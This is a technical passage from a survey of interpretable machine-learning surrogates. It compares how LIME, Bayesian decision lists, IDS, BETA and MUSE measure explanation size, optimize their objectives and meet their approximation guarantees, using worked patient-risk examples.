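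Counting every predicate can also overstate the work of explaining one decision, because a single false predicate is enough to rule out an earlier line. If the sixth line of the printed list labels a patient, a full explanation needs six predicates rather than ten. These are one failed predicate from each of the five earlier lines and the one predicate in the sixth.

A more serious problem is that the 2016 convention treats the default labels of decision sets and decision lists unequally. The default label adds nothing to a decision set's average rule length, even though a patient gets that label only when no rule in the set applies. The label therefore depends on the whole set, just as the last line of a list depends on the whole list. Yu and colleagues make this point about rule sets that describe only one label, where explaining the other label requires negating all the rules.

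In their paper on decision lists, Yu and colleagues propose a fairer measure, explanation size, which averages over instances instead of rules. For a list, it counts the predicates in every line down to the one that labels the instance. For a set, it takes the average length of the rules that the instance satisfies, or the whole set if it satisfies none. (Conflicting labels cost extra, and each rule's label counts as one more literal, which the next example leaves out.)

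The earlier decision set has two high-risk rules for patients aged 50 or over, one for smokers and one for those who do not exercise. The equivalent list tests age, then smoking, then exercise. Of 100 patients, 60 are under 50, 10 are older smokers, 20 are older non-smokers who exercise, and 10 are older non-smokers who do not. The list needs 1 predicate for each patient under 50, 2 for each older smoker and 3 for everyone else, an average of 1.7 per patient. The set needs 2 predicates for each of the 20 high-risk patients and all 4 for each of the other 80, an average of 3.6.

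A longer rule set can give shorter explanations. For example, adding two rules for low risk ("age is below 50" and "the patient exercises and does not smoke") removes the need for a default. The set then lists 7 predicates, but its average explanation falls to between 1.4 and 1.7 predicates, depending on how many of the younger patients satisfy both new rules.

Yu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Among models that fit their training data perfectly, the smallest decision lists had 9.1 literals on average and the smallest decision sets 23.3, but explanations took 7.0 literals for lists and 3.3 for sets. When they allowed training errors in exchange for shorter models, lists had fewer literals than sets both in total (2.4 against 6.9) and per explanation (2.1 against 3.4). But a list that tests one feature already has three literals (the feature and two labels), so an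 average of 2.4 means that many of these lists were little more than a default label.

If BDL's 8.46 is cumulative, the IDS table allows a similar rough estimate, assuming that each rule labels the same number of patients and that BDL's rules are all the same length. Counting the whole model for uncovered patients gives an average of about 7.7 predicates per patient for IDS (0.87 × 3.17 + 0.13 × 38) and about 9.7 for BDL (0.82 × 8.46 + 0.18 × 15.5). By this count, BDL's explanations are 1.3 times as long as IDS's, instead of 2.7 times.

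### Weights, local models and neighborhoods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measure the complexity of a linear explanation, which has no rules to count, by its number of nonzero weights. They limit each explanation to K features and assume that a person will look at no more than B explanations. In one of their experiments with human subjects, both limits were 6, so the six explanations contained at most 36 weights in total.

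The number of weights in a linear model does not determine how many predicates an equivalent rule set needs. For example, a model with ten equally weighted symptoms has ten weights whatever its threshold. If the threshold requires all ten symptoms, one rule with ten predicates gives the same labels. If it requires only one symptom, ten rules with one predicate each are enough. If it requires at least five, an exact copy takes 252 rules and 1,260 predicates.

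A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, suggests file size in bytes as a measure for any explanation. File size gives rules and weights a common unit, but it also depends on the length of the feature names. "Respiratory-Illness=Yes" has almost four times as many characters as "Age≥50", though both are single predicates.

Lakkaraju and Caruana compare BETA and LIME by number of neighborhoods, meaning the regions defined by BETA's descriptors and the local models in LIME. BETA reached about 85% agreement with 5 neighborhoods, while LIME needed about 20. This suggests that BETA can imitate the black box with fewer pieces, but each piece is a set of rules in BETA and a linear model in LIME. Five neighborhoods, each with four rules of four predicates, would have 80 predicates. Twenty linear models would have 40 weights if each used two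 features and 200 if each used ten. Lakkaraju and Caruana give no such totals, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is shorter to read.

The number of neighborhoods is more informative when LIME and BETA both put the same kind of model in each one. Lakkaraju and Caruana built two variants that allow this. LIME-DS replaces LIME's linear models with decision sets, so it can be compared with BETA, and BETA-LM fits a linear model in each of BETA's regions, so it can be compared with LIME. If the models inside the neighborhoods are also about equally large, the method that reaches the same fidelity with fewer neighborhoods has divided the input space better. The count still leaves out the length of BETA's descriptors, which add predicates to read but also show which rules apply to a patient, as LIME's local models do not.

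## How LIME and Bayesian decision lists are turned into global surrogates

LIME explains single predictions, and Bayesian decision lists (BDL) predict real outcomes, so neither produces a global surrogate in its original form. Lakkaraju and Caruana adapted both as baselines for BETA. Adapting BDL required only new training labels, but adapting LIME required combining many local models into one, and the published descriptions leave out most of that step.

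### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues first rewrite the instance x as a list x′ of yes/no features that a person can read. For a text, each feature records whether a word is present, even if the black box itself works with something less readable. LIME then picks the local model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box's probability for one label, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, π_x sets how much each nearby input counts, and Ω penalizes complexity. The formula allows trees or rule lists as local models, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear ones.

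To see how f behaves near x, LIME makes perturbed copies of the instance, each of which keeps a random selection of the features present in x′. (For tabular data, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, describe replacing a value with a random draw or a fixed reference value.) The black box returns a probability f(z) for each copy z. The copy's weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then minimizes the weighted squared error

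Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

over linear models with at most K nonzero weights. This limit is the complexity penalty, since Ω is zero up to K weights and infinite beyond. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

The earlier black box flags patients who have symptoms 1 and 2, or symptoms 3 and 4. Patient A has only symptoms 1 and 2. A perturbed copy of A can have both symptoms, only symptom 1, only symptom 2, or neither, and the black box flags only the copy with both. If the four copies count equally, the best linear model gives each symptom a weight of 1/3. The score is 2/3 with both symptoms and 1/3 with one, so a threshold of 1/2 reproduces the black box's label on every copy. Patient B, who has only symptoms 3 and 4, gets the same model for those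 two symptoms.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on interpretable classifiers trained to use at most 10 features for any prediction. The explanations recovered more than 90% of the features that each prediction used. This is good evidence that a local model identifies the right features, but it does not show how well the model labels other instances.

### From local models to a global one

Ribeiro and colleagues give the user an overview of the whole black box by showing B instances with their explanations. The algorithm that chooses these instances, submodular pick, first requires an explanation of every candidate. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took just under 3 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, explaining the predictions for all 33,000 people in the depression data that Lakkaraju and Caruana used would take about a day.

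LIME's submodular pick gives each feature j an importance I_j = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|), where wᵢⱼ is the feature's weight in explanation i. The score of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. The algorithm adds explanations one at a time, choosing the one that raises this score most. Because each feature counts only once, an explanation never adds more to the score of a set than to the score of any of its subsets. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

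Suppose 60 patients are like A and 40 are like B. Symptoms 1 and 2 each have an importance of √(60/3), or about 4.47, and symptoms 3 and 4 each have an importance of √(40/3), or about 3.65. The pick first selects a patient like A, which gives a score of 8.9. A second patient like A would add nothing, so the pick next selects one like B, which adds 7.3.

This score increases with the variety of features, but it does not depend on the black box's labels on other instances or on the signs of the weights. If smoking raises the predicted risk in one group and lowers it in another, the second group's explanation may add nothing to the score, although a reader who never sees it will misjudge that whole group.

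Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two text classifiers would do better on new web pages. The classifier with higher test accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) had lower accuracy on the new pages (57.3% against 69.0%). The experiment did not measure fidelity, but workers identified the better classifier more often when submodular pick chose the examples than when the examples were random.

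A global surrogate has to label every new instance, but LIME doesn't specify which local model to use, and the choice affects fidelity. The local models for patients A and B disagree on 6 of the 16 combinations of four symptoms. If we label each patient with the model for whichever of A and B they resemble more, the surrogate matches the black box on all 16 combinations (100% fidelity). If we average the two models' scores instead, it matches on 14 (88%) and mislabels A and B themselves. If we use A's model for everyone, it matches on 13 (81%).

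Lakkaraju and Caruana report agreement rates for LIME. Calculating these rates requires assigning each instance to a local model, but they do not say how they did this. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave LIME out of their comparison of cover and overlap because it does not assign instances to local models, yet they report fidelity for LIME-DS, which also needs these assignments.

### What LIME-DS leaves open

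The two papers describe LIME-DS only as LIME with a decision set in place of each linear model. For example, the single rule "if symptoms 1 and 2 are present, then flag" could replace the two weights around patient A.

The papers do not specify which learner fits these decision sets, or whether it trains on weighted perturbed copies or on real patients nearby. They also do not report how the instances were chosen, how many rules each set could contain, or whether the rule count on the trade-off curve is the total across all the local sets. The appendix by Lakkaraju and colleagues gives settings for IDS and BDL but none for LIME-DS.

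These choices could change the result considerably. Consider the black box that labels patients "high risk" if they are at least 50 and either smoke or do not exercise. Among patients of about 60, the rule "if the patient smokes, then high risk" is always true. If the local rules are pooled into one global set, this rule also covers every smoker under 50, for whom it is false. LIME-DS could therefore have low fidelity because of how the researchers combined its local models, rather than because of the local models themselves.

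Raising K or B traces a trade-off curve for LIME. B corresponds to the number of neighborhoods on Lakkaraju and Caruana's curve. For LIME-DS, the natural settings to vary are the number of local sets and the number of rules in each, so a budget of 20 rules could mean four sets of five or twenty sets of one.

The kernel width σ affects fidelity but not length. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* argues that LIME's default width, ¾√n for n features, is too large to count as local. On a wine data set with 13 features, LIME's typical error in imitating a simple classifier's probabilities was 0.652 at the default width of about 2.7 and 0.009 at a width of 0.1. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the test region grows with the width. The paper's method draws its samples directly from the neighborhood and fits a piecewise linear model, which reduced the error at the default width to 0.245.

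### Local surrogates since LIME

Knab and colleagues sort the many variants of LIME by the step they change and by the problem they address. One such problem is instability, since LIME's random perturbations can produce different explanations of the same prediction on different runs.

LIME-DS is based on the idea that rules make better local models than weights do, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* gives indirect evidence on this. An ordinary decision tree, whose paths are rules, fitted a neural network's local predictions better than a linear model on six of eight data sets. It did much worse on the other two, with an R² of 0.56 against 0.89 on a diabetes data set and 0.51 against 0.87 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. The paper's own surrogate, a tree with gradual instead of sharp tests, beat the ordinary tree on all eight. But it was less stable than the linear model on some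 data, with a stability score of 0.82 against 0.98 on a set of digits.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) also builds a global surrogate by selecting a few local models from many, but it scores a selection by how well the chosen models imitate the black box. One version counts the instances that at least one selected model predicts within an error tolerance. Another minimizes the average error when each instance gets the selected model that fits it best. On many problems, as few as five models were enough.

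This is a better criterion for a surrogate than feature coverage, but finding the best-fitting model for an instance requires the black box's output. By that standard, the pair of models "always high risk" and "always low risk" would have perfect fidelity, because one of them always matches the black box. Labeling a new patient without running the black box still requires a rule that assigns patients to models by their features. Seppäläinen and colleagues also describe an earlier method, GLocalX, which merges local rules into one global explanation and so comes closer to what LIME-DS needs.

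### How a Bayesian decision list is learned

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, learn decision lists that give a probability on each line. Their introductory example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

- If male and adult, then survival probability 21%;
- else if third class, then 44%;
- else if first class, then 96%;
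- else 88%.

The method begins by mining candidate conditions. It collects every combination of features that applies to enough instances and has few enough predicates, and the list can use only these. A generative model then describes how a list and its labels could have arisen:

1. Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, cut off at the number of candidates.
2. For each rule, draw the number of predicates from a Poisson distribution with parameter η, restricted to the widths still available. Then pick an unused candidate of that width at random.
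3. For each rule and for the final "else", draw the label probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameter α.
4. For each instance, find the first rule that applies and draw the label from that rule's probabilities.

The Titanic list has three rules, with widths of 2, 1 and 1. If α is 1 for both labels, every survival probability is equally likely before seeing the data. The estimated survival probability for a line that covers N passengers, s of whom survived, is then (s + 1)/(N + 2).

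To learn a list from the labels, the method uses each list's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (from steps 1 and 2) times the probability of the observed labels under that list. There are far too many lists to score them all, so the method samples them with a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo). Each step proposes moving a rule, adding a candidate rule or removing a rule. The method accepts or rejects each proposal so that, in the long run, the walk visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability.

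A reader needs a single list, but the most probable one may be much too short, because there are far more long lists than short ones and each long list gets a smaller share of the prior. Letham and colleagues therefore average the length and width of the sampled lists and choose the most probable sampled list that is close to both averages. Using all the sampled lists together predicted strokes slightly better (0.775 against 0.756, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the result was unreadable.

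### The priors as complexity controls

Suppose a three-rule list leaves 102 patients to its final line, 100 at low risk and 2 at high risk. A candidate rule with two predicates would match only the 2 high-risk patients. With α = 1, adding this rule makes the observed labels about 1,750 times as probable.

The prior favors the shorter list. Adding a fourth rule multiplies the prior by λ/4 and by the probability of the new rule. If candidate rules have one or two predicates and η is 1, the probability of a width of two is 1/3, which is split equally among the candidates of that width. With 2,000 such candidates and λ = 3, the prior falls by a factor of 8,000, and the shorter list has the higher posterior probability. With λ = 20, the prior falls by a factor of only 1,200, and the longer list does.

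To trace a trade-off curve for BDL, a researcher raises λ to get more rules or η to get rules with more conditions. Both parameters only shape the prior, so the data can override them. Letham and colleagues set λ to 3 for their stroke data, but all five of their lists had a length of seven, including the final "else", because the labels of 12,586 patients outweighed the prior. For firmer control, a researcher could limit the number of conditions in each mined candidate, or keep the most probable sampled list of each length.

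Lakkaraju and colleagues set BDL's λ to 20 and η to 7, the same numbers that MUSE uses as upper limits on the number of rules and their width. In BDL, they are roughly the prior means of those quantities. An η of 7 makes a width of seven predicates 23 times as probable under the prior as a width of one, provided that mining produces rules of both widths. Letham and colleagues set η to 1 for their stroke data. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not say which settings they varied to draw BDL's curve.

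### Training on the black box's labels

BDL's probabilities mean something different when it trains on the black box's labels instead of actual outcomes. Titanic passengers of the same sex, age group and class often had different fates, so no list that uses only these features can predict everyone correctly. A deterministic black box with the same three features gives such passengers the same label. There are at most 16 combinations of these features (counting crew as a class), so a list of 15 rules and an "else" can copy it exactly. A probability of 44% would then mean that a line groups passengers whom the black box labels differently.

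Letham and colleagues tested a similar case with tic-tac-toe, where the final board determines whether X has won. Their list contained the eight ways to win and labeled every held-out board correctly, while the tree learners C5.0 and CART reached 94% and 90%. But they had set λ to 8 and η to 3, which match the eight winning lines of three squares each, and someone building a surrogate does not know the right size in advance.

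Measuring agreement also requires one label per line, and the obvious choice is the more probable one. The Titanic list then predicts "died", "died", "survived", "survived", so its third rule no longer changes any prediction. In the stroke list that Letham and colleagues print, only the first of six rules gives a risk above 50%, and the other five would assign the same label as the final line. BDL adds rules to improve its probabilities, and some of them don't improve the agreement rate. This should happen less often with a deterministic black box, since a rule that isolates one of its labels gets a probability near 0% or 100%.

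A researcher can have the black box label as many training instances as they like, and the number they choose also affects the list. If the 100 low-risk and 2 high-risk patients become 200 and 4, adding the fourth rule makes the labels about 14 million times as probable, instead of 1,750 times, while the prior's penalty stays the same. At a fixed λ, BDL therefore tends to produce longer lists as the sample grows, so its trade-off curve depends on the sample size.

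### Later rule-list learners

Newer methods replace BDL's random walk with other searches. CORELS, which Vidal and Ferry describe, finds the best ordering of a fixed set of mined rules by branch and bound, a search that discards groups of lists that provably cannot include the best one. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes an integer program for falling rule lists, in which the probability of the positive label drops from line to line, so the highest-risk patients come first.

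For surrogates, changing the objective may help more than improving the search. Vidal and Ferry minimize the number of mislabeled training instances plus a penalty λ on the total number of literals. When the labels come from a black box, those errors are the surrogate's disagreements with it, so a rule that only refines a probability doesn't improve the objective. Raising this λ shortens the list, the opposite of its effect in BDL.

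It is unclear how much a better search helps. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) cites work on optimal decision trees in which simple greedy methods often matched the optimum or came close, and predicts that better search algorithms will have trouble beating greedy methods consistently. The tic-tac-toe result suggests that better search can help, but tic-tac-toe is unusual in having a short, perfect answer.

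If some decision list with one predicate per line fits all the labels, a simple algorithm that Ronald Rivest published in 1987 finds such a list quickly, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features. Noise in real outcomes usually rules out a perfect fit, but one is possible when the labels come from a deterministic black box. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (2026) builds on Rivest's algorithm and achieves nearly the same guarantees while limiting what the list can reveal about any one training record, which would be useful for a surrogate trained on patient data.

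## How decision sets and two-level decision sets are optimized

IDS, BETA and MUSE first mine a long list of candidate conditions from the data, then search for the combination of rules that scores highest on a weighted sum of goals such as few predicates, little overlap and few wrong labels. Training IDS on the black box's labels makes its accuracy terms measure fidelity.

### Mining the candidate conditions

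All three methods mine conditions with Apriori, an algorithm that finds every conjunction of predicates that holds for at least a set share of the instances. The share is 1% in the published experiments on IDS and MUSE, or 330 of the 33,000 people in the depression data. Adding a predicate to a condition can never increase the number of people who satisfy it, so Apriori counts single predicates, discards those below the threshold, joins the rest into pairs, counts those, and continues with longer conditions. If only 250 people are over 70 and smoke, it never counts "over 70, smokes and has a BMI of at least 30".

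Zhang and Gionis (2020) object in *Diverse Rule Sets* that the number of frequent conditions can grow exponentially, and that a frequent condition may not help distinguish the labels. For example, "has insurance and has seen a doctor" may hold for most patients but be useless for predicting their risk. But mining for accurate conditions is harder, because adding a predicate can raise or lower a rule's accuracy, so no shortcut like Apriori's is available.

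The threshold also limits fidelity. If the black box treats a group of 200 people differently from everyone else, IDS cannot produce a rule for that group alone. BETA and MUSE sometimes can, because each of their rules joins two mined conditions. If a descriptor holds for 20% of people and an inner condition holds for 3%, both may hold for only 0.6%, or 198 people.

### The seven terms of the IDS objective

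IDS pairs each mined condition with each label to form candidate rules, so 100 conditions and two labels give 200 candidates. It then looks for the subset that maximizes λ₁f₁ + … + λ₇f₇, where the weights λ are zero or positive. In the table, m is the number of mined conditions, L is the length of the longest one, and N is the number of instances.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| f₁ | m − number of rules |
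| f₂ | L × m − total predicates |
| f₃ | N × m² − overlap between rules with the same label |
| f₄ | N × m² − overlap between rules with different labels |
| f₅ | Number of labels that have at least one rule |
| f₆ | N × m − wrongly labeled instances, added up over the rules |
| f₇ | Number of instances that at least one rule labels correctly |

Five of the terms subtract a penalty from a large constant. The constants don't affect which rule set is best. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec add them to keep every term at or above zero, which the theorem behind their guarantee requires. The constants are slightly too small for this, because they are based on m candidate rules in total when there are m for each label. With two labels and 100 conditions, the set of all 200 rules scores 100 − 200 = −100 on f₁. Larger constants would fix this.

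When no rule covers an instance, IDS gives it the most common label in the training data. When several rules do, it uses the one with the highest F1 score. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec adjusted the weights one at a time and kept the combination that predicted best on held-out data, as long as the resulting decision set had at most 15 rules, left at most 15% of instances uncovered and met similar limits on overlap and length.

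### Smooth local search

IDS searches with an algorithm called smooth local search, which keeps a working set A of promising rules but judges each rule in random company:

1. Start with A empty, and estimate the best possible score from a random half of the candidates.
2. Draw many random rule sets, each of which includes a rule with probability 2/3 if it is in A and 1/3 if it is not.
3. For each candidate, estimate how much higher the score is on average when the rule is in the random set than when it is out.
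4. If some rule outside A adds more than a threshold, put it in A and return to step 2. If some rule in A lowers the score by more than the same threshold, remove it and return to step 2.
5. When no rule qualifies, return a random set drawn in one of two ways, and keep whichever scores better.

One way to choose the final rules is to draw again, including each rule in A with probability 2/3 and each rule outside A with probability 1/3. The other is to choose exactly the rules outside A. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec cite a theorem that the better of the two has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the optimum.

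Neither output is likely to be short. If there are n candidates and A contains a of them, the first output averages (n + a)/3 rules, which is at least a third of all candidates. The second has n − a rules, which is small only if almost every candidate is in A. With 200 candidates, the first output averages at least 67 rules. The published IDS model for six diseases has 12, so it was probably produced by a different search from the printed one. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who independently reimplemented IDS in *PyIDS*, note that the original code also offers a deterministic local search. They also found that smooth local search can return quite different rule sets on different runs, as expected from an algorithm that ends with a random draw.

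The threshold in step 4 is also a problem because it is twice the estimated best score divided by n². Suppose all weights are equal and there are two labels, 100 conditions and 33,000 instances. The constants in f₃ and f₄ add up to 660 million, and n² is 40,000, so the threshold is about 33,000. To enter A, a rule would have to give nearly every instance a correct label it did not have before. No useful rule does this, so A stays empty and the algorithm returns either a random third of the candidates or all of them. A much higher weight on f₇ would let some rules into A.

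### Rules with a descriptor, a condition and a label

BETA and MUSE search over rules written as triples (q, s, c), where q is the subspace descriptor, s is the inner condition and c is the label. An instance satisfies a rule if it satisfies both q and s. If it satisfies only one rule, it gets that rule's label. If it satisfies several, it gets the label of the one that agrees with the black box most often. If it satisfies none, it gets the default label.

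The descriptors and the inner conditions come from the same mined list unless the user intervenes. With 100 conditions in each role and two labels, there are 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 possible triples. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues introduced the objective's five terms for BETA in 2017, and Lakkaraju and colleagues kept them for MUSE. In the table, p is the number of descriptor-condition pairs (10,000 here) and W is the length of the longest candidate. The last column gives each constant for N = 33,000 and W = 7.

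| Term | Formula | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 × W × p − total predicates | 140,000 |
| f₂ | W × p − feature overlap | 70,000 |
| f₃ | N × p² − rule overlap | 3.3 trillion |
| f₄ | Cover | none |
| f₅ | N × p − disagreement | 330 million |

Size, maximum width and the number of descriptors have hard limits, which are 20, 7 and 5 in the MUSE experiments.

BETA and MUSE replace IDS's reward for correctly covered instances (f₇) with a reward for covering instances, whether or not the label is correct. If the weights are equal, a rule that covers a new instance with the wrong label gains one point for cover and loses one for disagreement, so the error leaves the score unchanged. In IDS, the same error lowers the score by one point. The error therefore lowers the score in BETA or MUSE only if disagreement has a larger weight than cover.

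### A candidate set scored by hand

The earlier black box labels patients "high risk" if they are at least 50 and either smoke or do not exercise. Of 100 patients, 60 are under 50, 20 are older non-smokers who exercise, 10 are older non-smokers who do not, and 10 are older smokers. Suppose that 4 of these smokers do not exercise. There is one candidate descriptor, "age is at least 50", and the candidate rules under it are:

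- Rule A: if the patient smokes, then high risk. (It covers 10 patients, all correctly.)
- Rule B: if the patient does not exercise, then high risk. (It covers 14, all correctly.)
- Rule C: if the patient exercises, then low risk. (It covers 26, including 6 smokers whom the black box calls high risk.)

The table gives the score of every combination when all weights equal 1. Feature overlap is always zero because the descriptor tests age and the inner conditions do not.

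| Rules | Predicates | Rule overlap | Cover | Disagreement | Gain over no rules | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| A | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 12 | 94% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 26 | 6 | 18 | 80% |
| A, B | 4 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| A, C | 4 | 12 | 30 | 6 | 8 | 90% |
| B, C | 4 | 0 | 40 | 6 | 30 | 94% |
| A, B, C | 6 | 20 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 100% |

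Rules B and C together have the best score, a gain of 40 − 4 − 6 = 30, but they agree with the black box on only 94 patients. Rules A and B agree with it on all 100 but gain only 8, because the 4 patients who satisfy both rules subtract 8 points and the 60 younger patients add nothing. With all three rules, the tie-break gives A's label to the six patients who satisfy both A and C, because A is always right and C is right on only 20 of its 26 patients.

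Raising the weight on disagreement above 4 makes rule B alone the best choice, rather than A and B together. B has no disagreement either, because the 6 patients it misses get their wrong label from the default, and disagreement doesn't count the default's errors. A and B together are best if overlap has a weight of 0.25 and disagreement a weight of 4.

Equal weights can favor a bad rule. "If the patient exercises, then high risk" is wrong about 20 of the 26 patients it covers. Adding it to an empty rule set still raises the score by 26 − 20 − 2 = 4 points, although agreement falls from 80% to 66%.

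The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal. Filip and Kliegr point out that the terms of the IDS objective are on different scales, which makes the weights hard for a user to set by hand. The same is true of MUSE. If all weights are equal, one extra predicate is penalized as much as one wrong label, so in a data set of 33,000 people the penalty for adding a predicate is almost negligible.

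Lakkaraju and colleagues start every weight at 100 and lower the weights one at a time until the rules cover less than 95% of a validation set or more than 5% of its instances satisfy multiple rules. They also stop if the surrogate's labels fail to match the black box's on "more than 85%" of instances. They presumably meant to stop when fewer than 85% match, since the printed condition would allow a surrogate that disagrees with the black box on most instances.

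### Search by deletion and exchange

BETA and MUSE use a different local search. It starts with the highest-scoring single rule and then tries deleting a rule or making an exchange. An exchange adds a new rule and removes up to three old ones, provided that the result respects the limits. The search accepts a change only if it multiplies the score by at least 1 + δ/n⁴, where n is the number of candidates and δ is a small positive number. When no change qualifies, the algorithm sets aside the rules it has found and starts again on the remaining candidates. After four rounds, it returns the best of the four sets.

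As printed, every exchange removes at least one rule for the one it adds, so the set, which starts with one rule, can never grow. In the example, the search would start with rule C and stop there, because replacing C with A or B lowers the score. If an exchange may also add a rule without removing any, the search adds B and reaches the best set. The published explanations have many rules, so the code must allow such additions.

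The constants are less of a problem here than in smooth local search. With 20,000 candidates, n⁴ is 1.6 × 10¹⁷, so even when the total score is 3.3 trillion, a change has to add only about 0.00002 × δ points to qualify. The number of possible changes is a bigger obstacle. There are 1,351 ways to remove up to three rules from a set of 20, and any one of about 20,000 candidates can then be added, so there are about 27 million exchanges to consider at each step.

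### Regions chosen by the user

The two-level format lets a user ask how the black box behaves across particular features. A doctor who wants to compare patients by exercise and smoking names those two features, and the method keeps only the candidate descriptors that use no others. The inner conditions can still use any feature. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that the feature-overlap term ensures that the named features stay out of the inner conditions, but the term is only a penalty, so a rule can still use a named feature there if it improves the rest of the objective enough.

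Customization can reduce fidelity. Every rule set that meets the doctor's restriction was already available without it, so the restriction cannot raise the best possible score. The limit on descriptors also restricts how many features a user can usefully name. Two yes/no features divide patients into four groups, which fit within the limit of five, but three make eight groups, so the surrogate has to merge some or leave them out.

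### Checking the guarantees

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their search reaches at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible score, where k is the number of limits. For k = 3 this is just under 3/16, which they round to 1/5. The guarantee requires the objective to be submodular and each limit to be a matroid.

The score in LIME's submodular pick is also submodular. For any such function f, whenever A is a subset of B and e is not in B,

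f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

Cover has this property because, as the set grows, the number of uncovered instances a new rule can find either falls or stays the same. A limit is a matroid if it meets three conditions: the empty set is allowed, every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and whenever A and B are allowed and B is larger, some element of B that is not in A can be added to A without breaking the limit. The last condition, called the exchange property, prevents a search from getting stuck at a set that is smaller than another allowed set.

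The following checks are derivations from the published formulas, and a reader can repeat each of them by hand.

#### The empty rule set already meets the bound

With the constants in the table above and all weights set to 1, a surrogate with no rules scores 3,300,330,210,000, because it has no predicates, overlap or disagreement to subtract from the constants. Any other rule set can beat this score only through cover, which adds at most 33,000. The empty set therefore reaches at least 99.999999% of the best possible score, while the guarantee is only for about 20%.

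The empty set would score less than a fifth of the optimum only if cover added more than four times the empty set's score. That would require a weight on cover about 400 million times as large as the other weights. In MUSE's tuning, every weight starts at 100 and can only fall, so the weight on rule overlap would have to drop below 0.00000025.

The same problem affects the 2/5 guarantee for IDS. With equal weights, 100 mined conditions and 150,000 patients, the empty set scores just over 3 billion, and no rule set can add more than 150,006 (one point per patient and one for each of six diseases), so the empty set reaches 99.995% of the optimum. Zhang and Gionis cite a newer algorithm that guarantees half the optimum for this kind of problem, but the empty set meets that bound too.

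A guarantee about the gain over the empty set would be more useful. In the hand-scored example, the constants add up to 1,209 and the best set scores 1,239. The empty set therefore scores 97.6% of the optimum while achieving none of the possible gain of 30. Subtracting the constants would leave only the gain, but the score could then be negative, and the theorem would no longer apply.

#### The limit on descriptors is not a matroid

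Suppose only one descriptor is allowed. Set A has one rule under "age is at least 50", and set B has two rules under "age is below 50". Both sets are allowed and B is larger, but adding either of B's rules to A gives two descriptors, so the exchange property fails. It also fails for MUSE's limit of five descriptors, for example when A has five rules under five different descriptors and B has six rules under a sixth.

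The other two limits are matroids. A cap on the number of rules satisfies the exchange property, and a cap on width removes the wide candidates before the search begins. The limit on descriptors also causes no trouble if there are too few candidate descriptors to exceed it, for example when a user names a single yes/no feature.

#### The feature-overlap term is not submodular

Feature overlap compares every different descriptor with every inner condition in the set. Consider these rules:

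- Rule 1: descriptor "age is at least 50", condition "smokes".
- Rule 2: descriptor "smokes", condition "BMI is at least 30".
- Rule 3: descriptor "smokes", condition "BMI is below 30".

Let A contain rule 1, and let B contain rules 1 and 2. Adding rule 3 to A introduces the descriptor "smokes", which shares a feature with rule 1's condition, so feature overlap rises from 0 to 1 and f₂ falls by 1. In B, rule 2 has already introduced that descriptor and the overlap is already 1, so adding rule 3 leaves f₂ unchanged. The change is therefore −1 for the smaller set and 0 for the larger set, but submodularity requires the smaller set's change to be at least as great.

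Rules 2 and 3 cover different patients, so adding rule 3 changes the other terms (cover, rule overlap, predicates and disagreement) by the same amounts in A and in B. The whole objective is therefore not submodular if feature overlap has a positive weight. The published proof fails because it assumes that a new rule adds at least as much feature overlap to a larger set, which is false if the larger set already contains the rule's descriptor. Comparing each descriptor only with the conditions of its own rules would fix the feature-overlap term.

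With that repair and a fixed list of descriptors, the search's only constraint is the number of rules, and the formula guarantees about 1/4 of the optimum. The empty set would still meet this bound. These results don't show that the methods find bad rules, because a local search can work well without a guarantee. Only experiments can show whether this one does.

### Running time

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec claim that IDS learns from hundreds of thousands of instances in a few minutes, but Filip and Kliegr could not confirm this. They wrote PyIDS to be faster than the original code, mainly by computing each rule's cover and the overlap of each pair of rules once and storing the results. With 35 candidate rules, PyIDS took about 4 seconds on a small data set of flowers, and it was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original. On public data sets of about the size Lakkaraju and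 colleagues used in 2016, however, both programs were prohibitively slow.

The number of candidate rules seems to matter more than the number of instances. PyIDS's running time hardly changed as the data grew, which Filip and Kliegr attribute to the stored results. But the number of overlaps to store grows with the square of the number of rules, and smooth local search re-estimates the value of every candidate each time it changes A. Zhang and Gionis also found the original code slow. They could run it with at most hundreds of candidate rules and report no IDS results for their two largest data sets, of 7,195 and 16,348 records.

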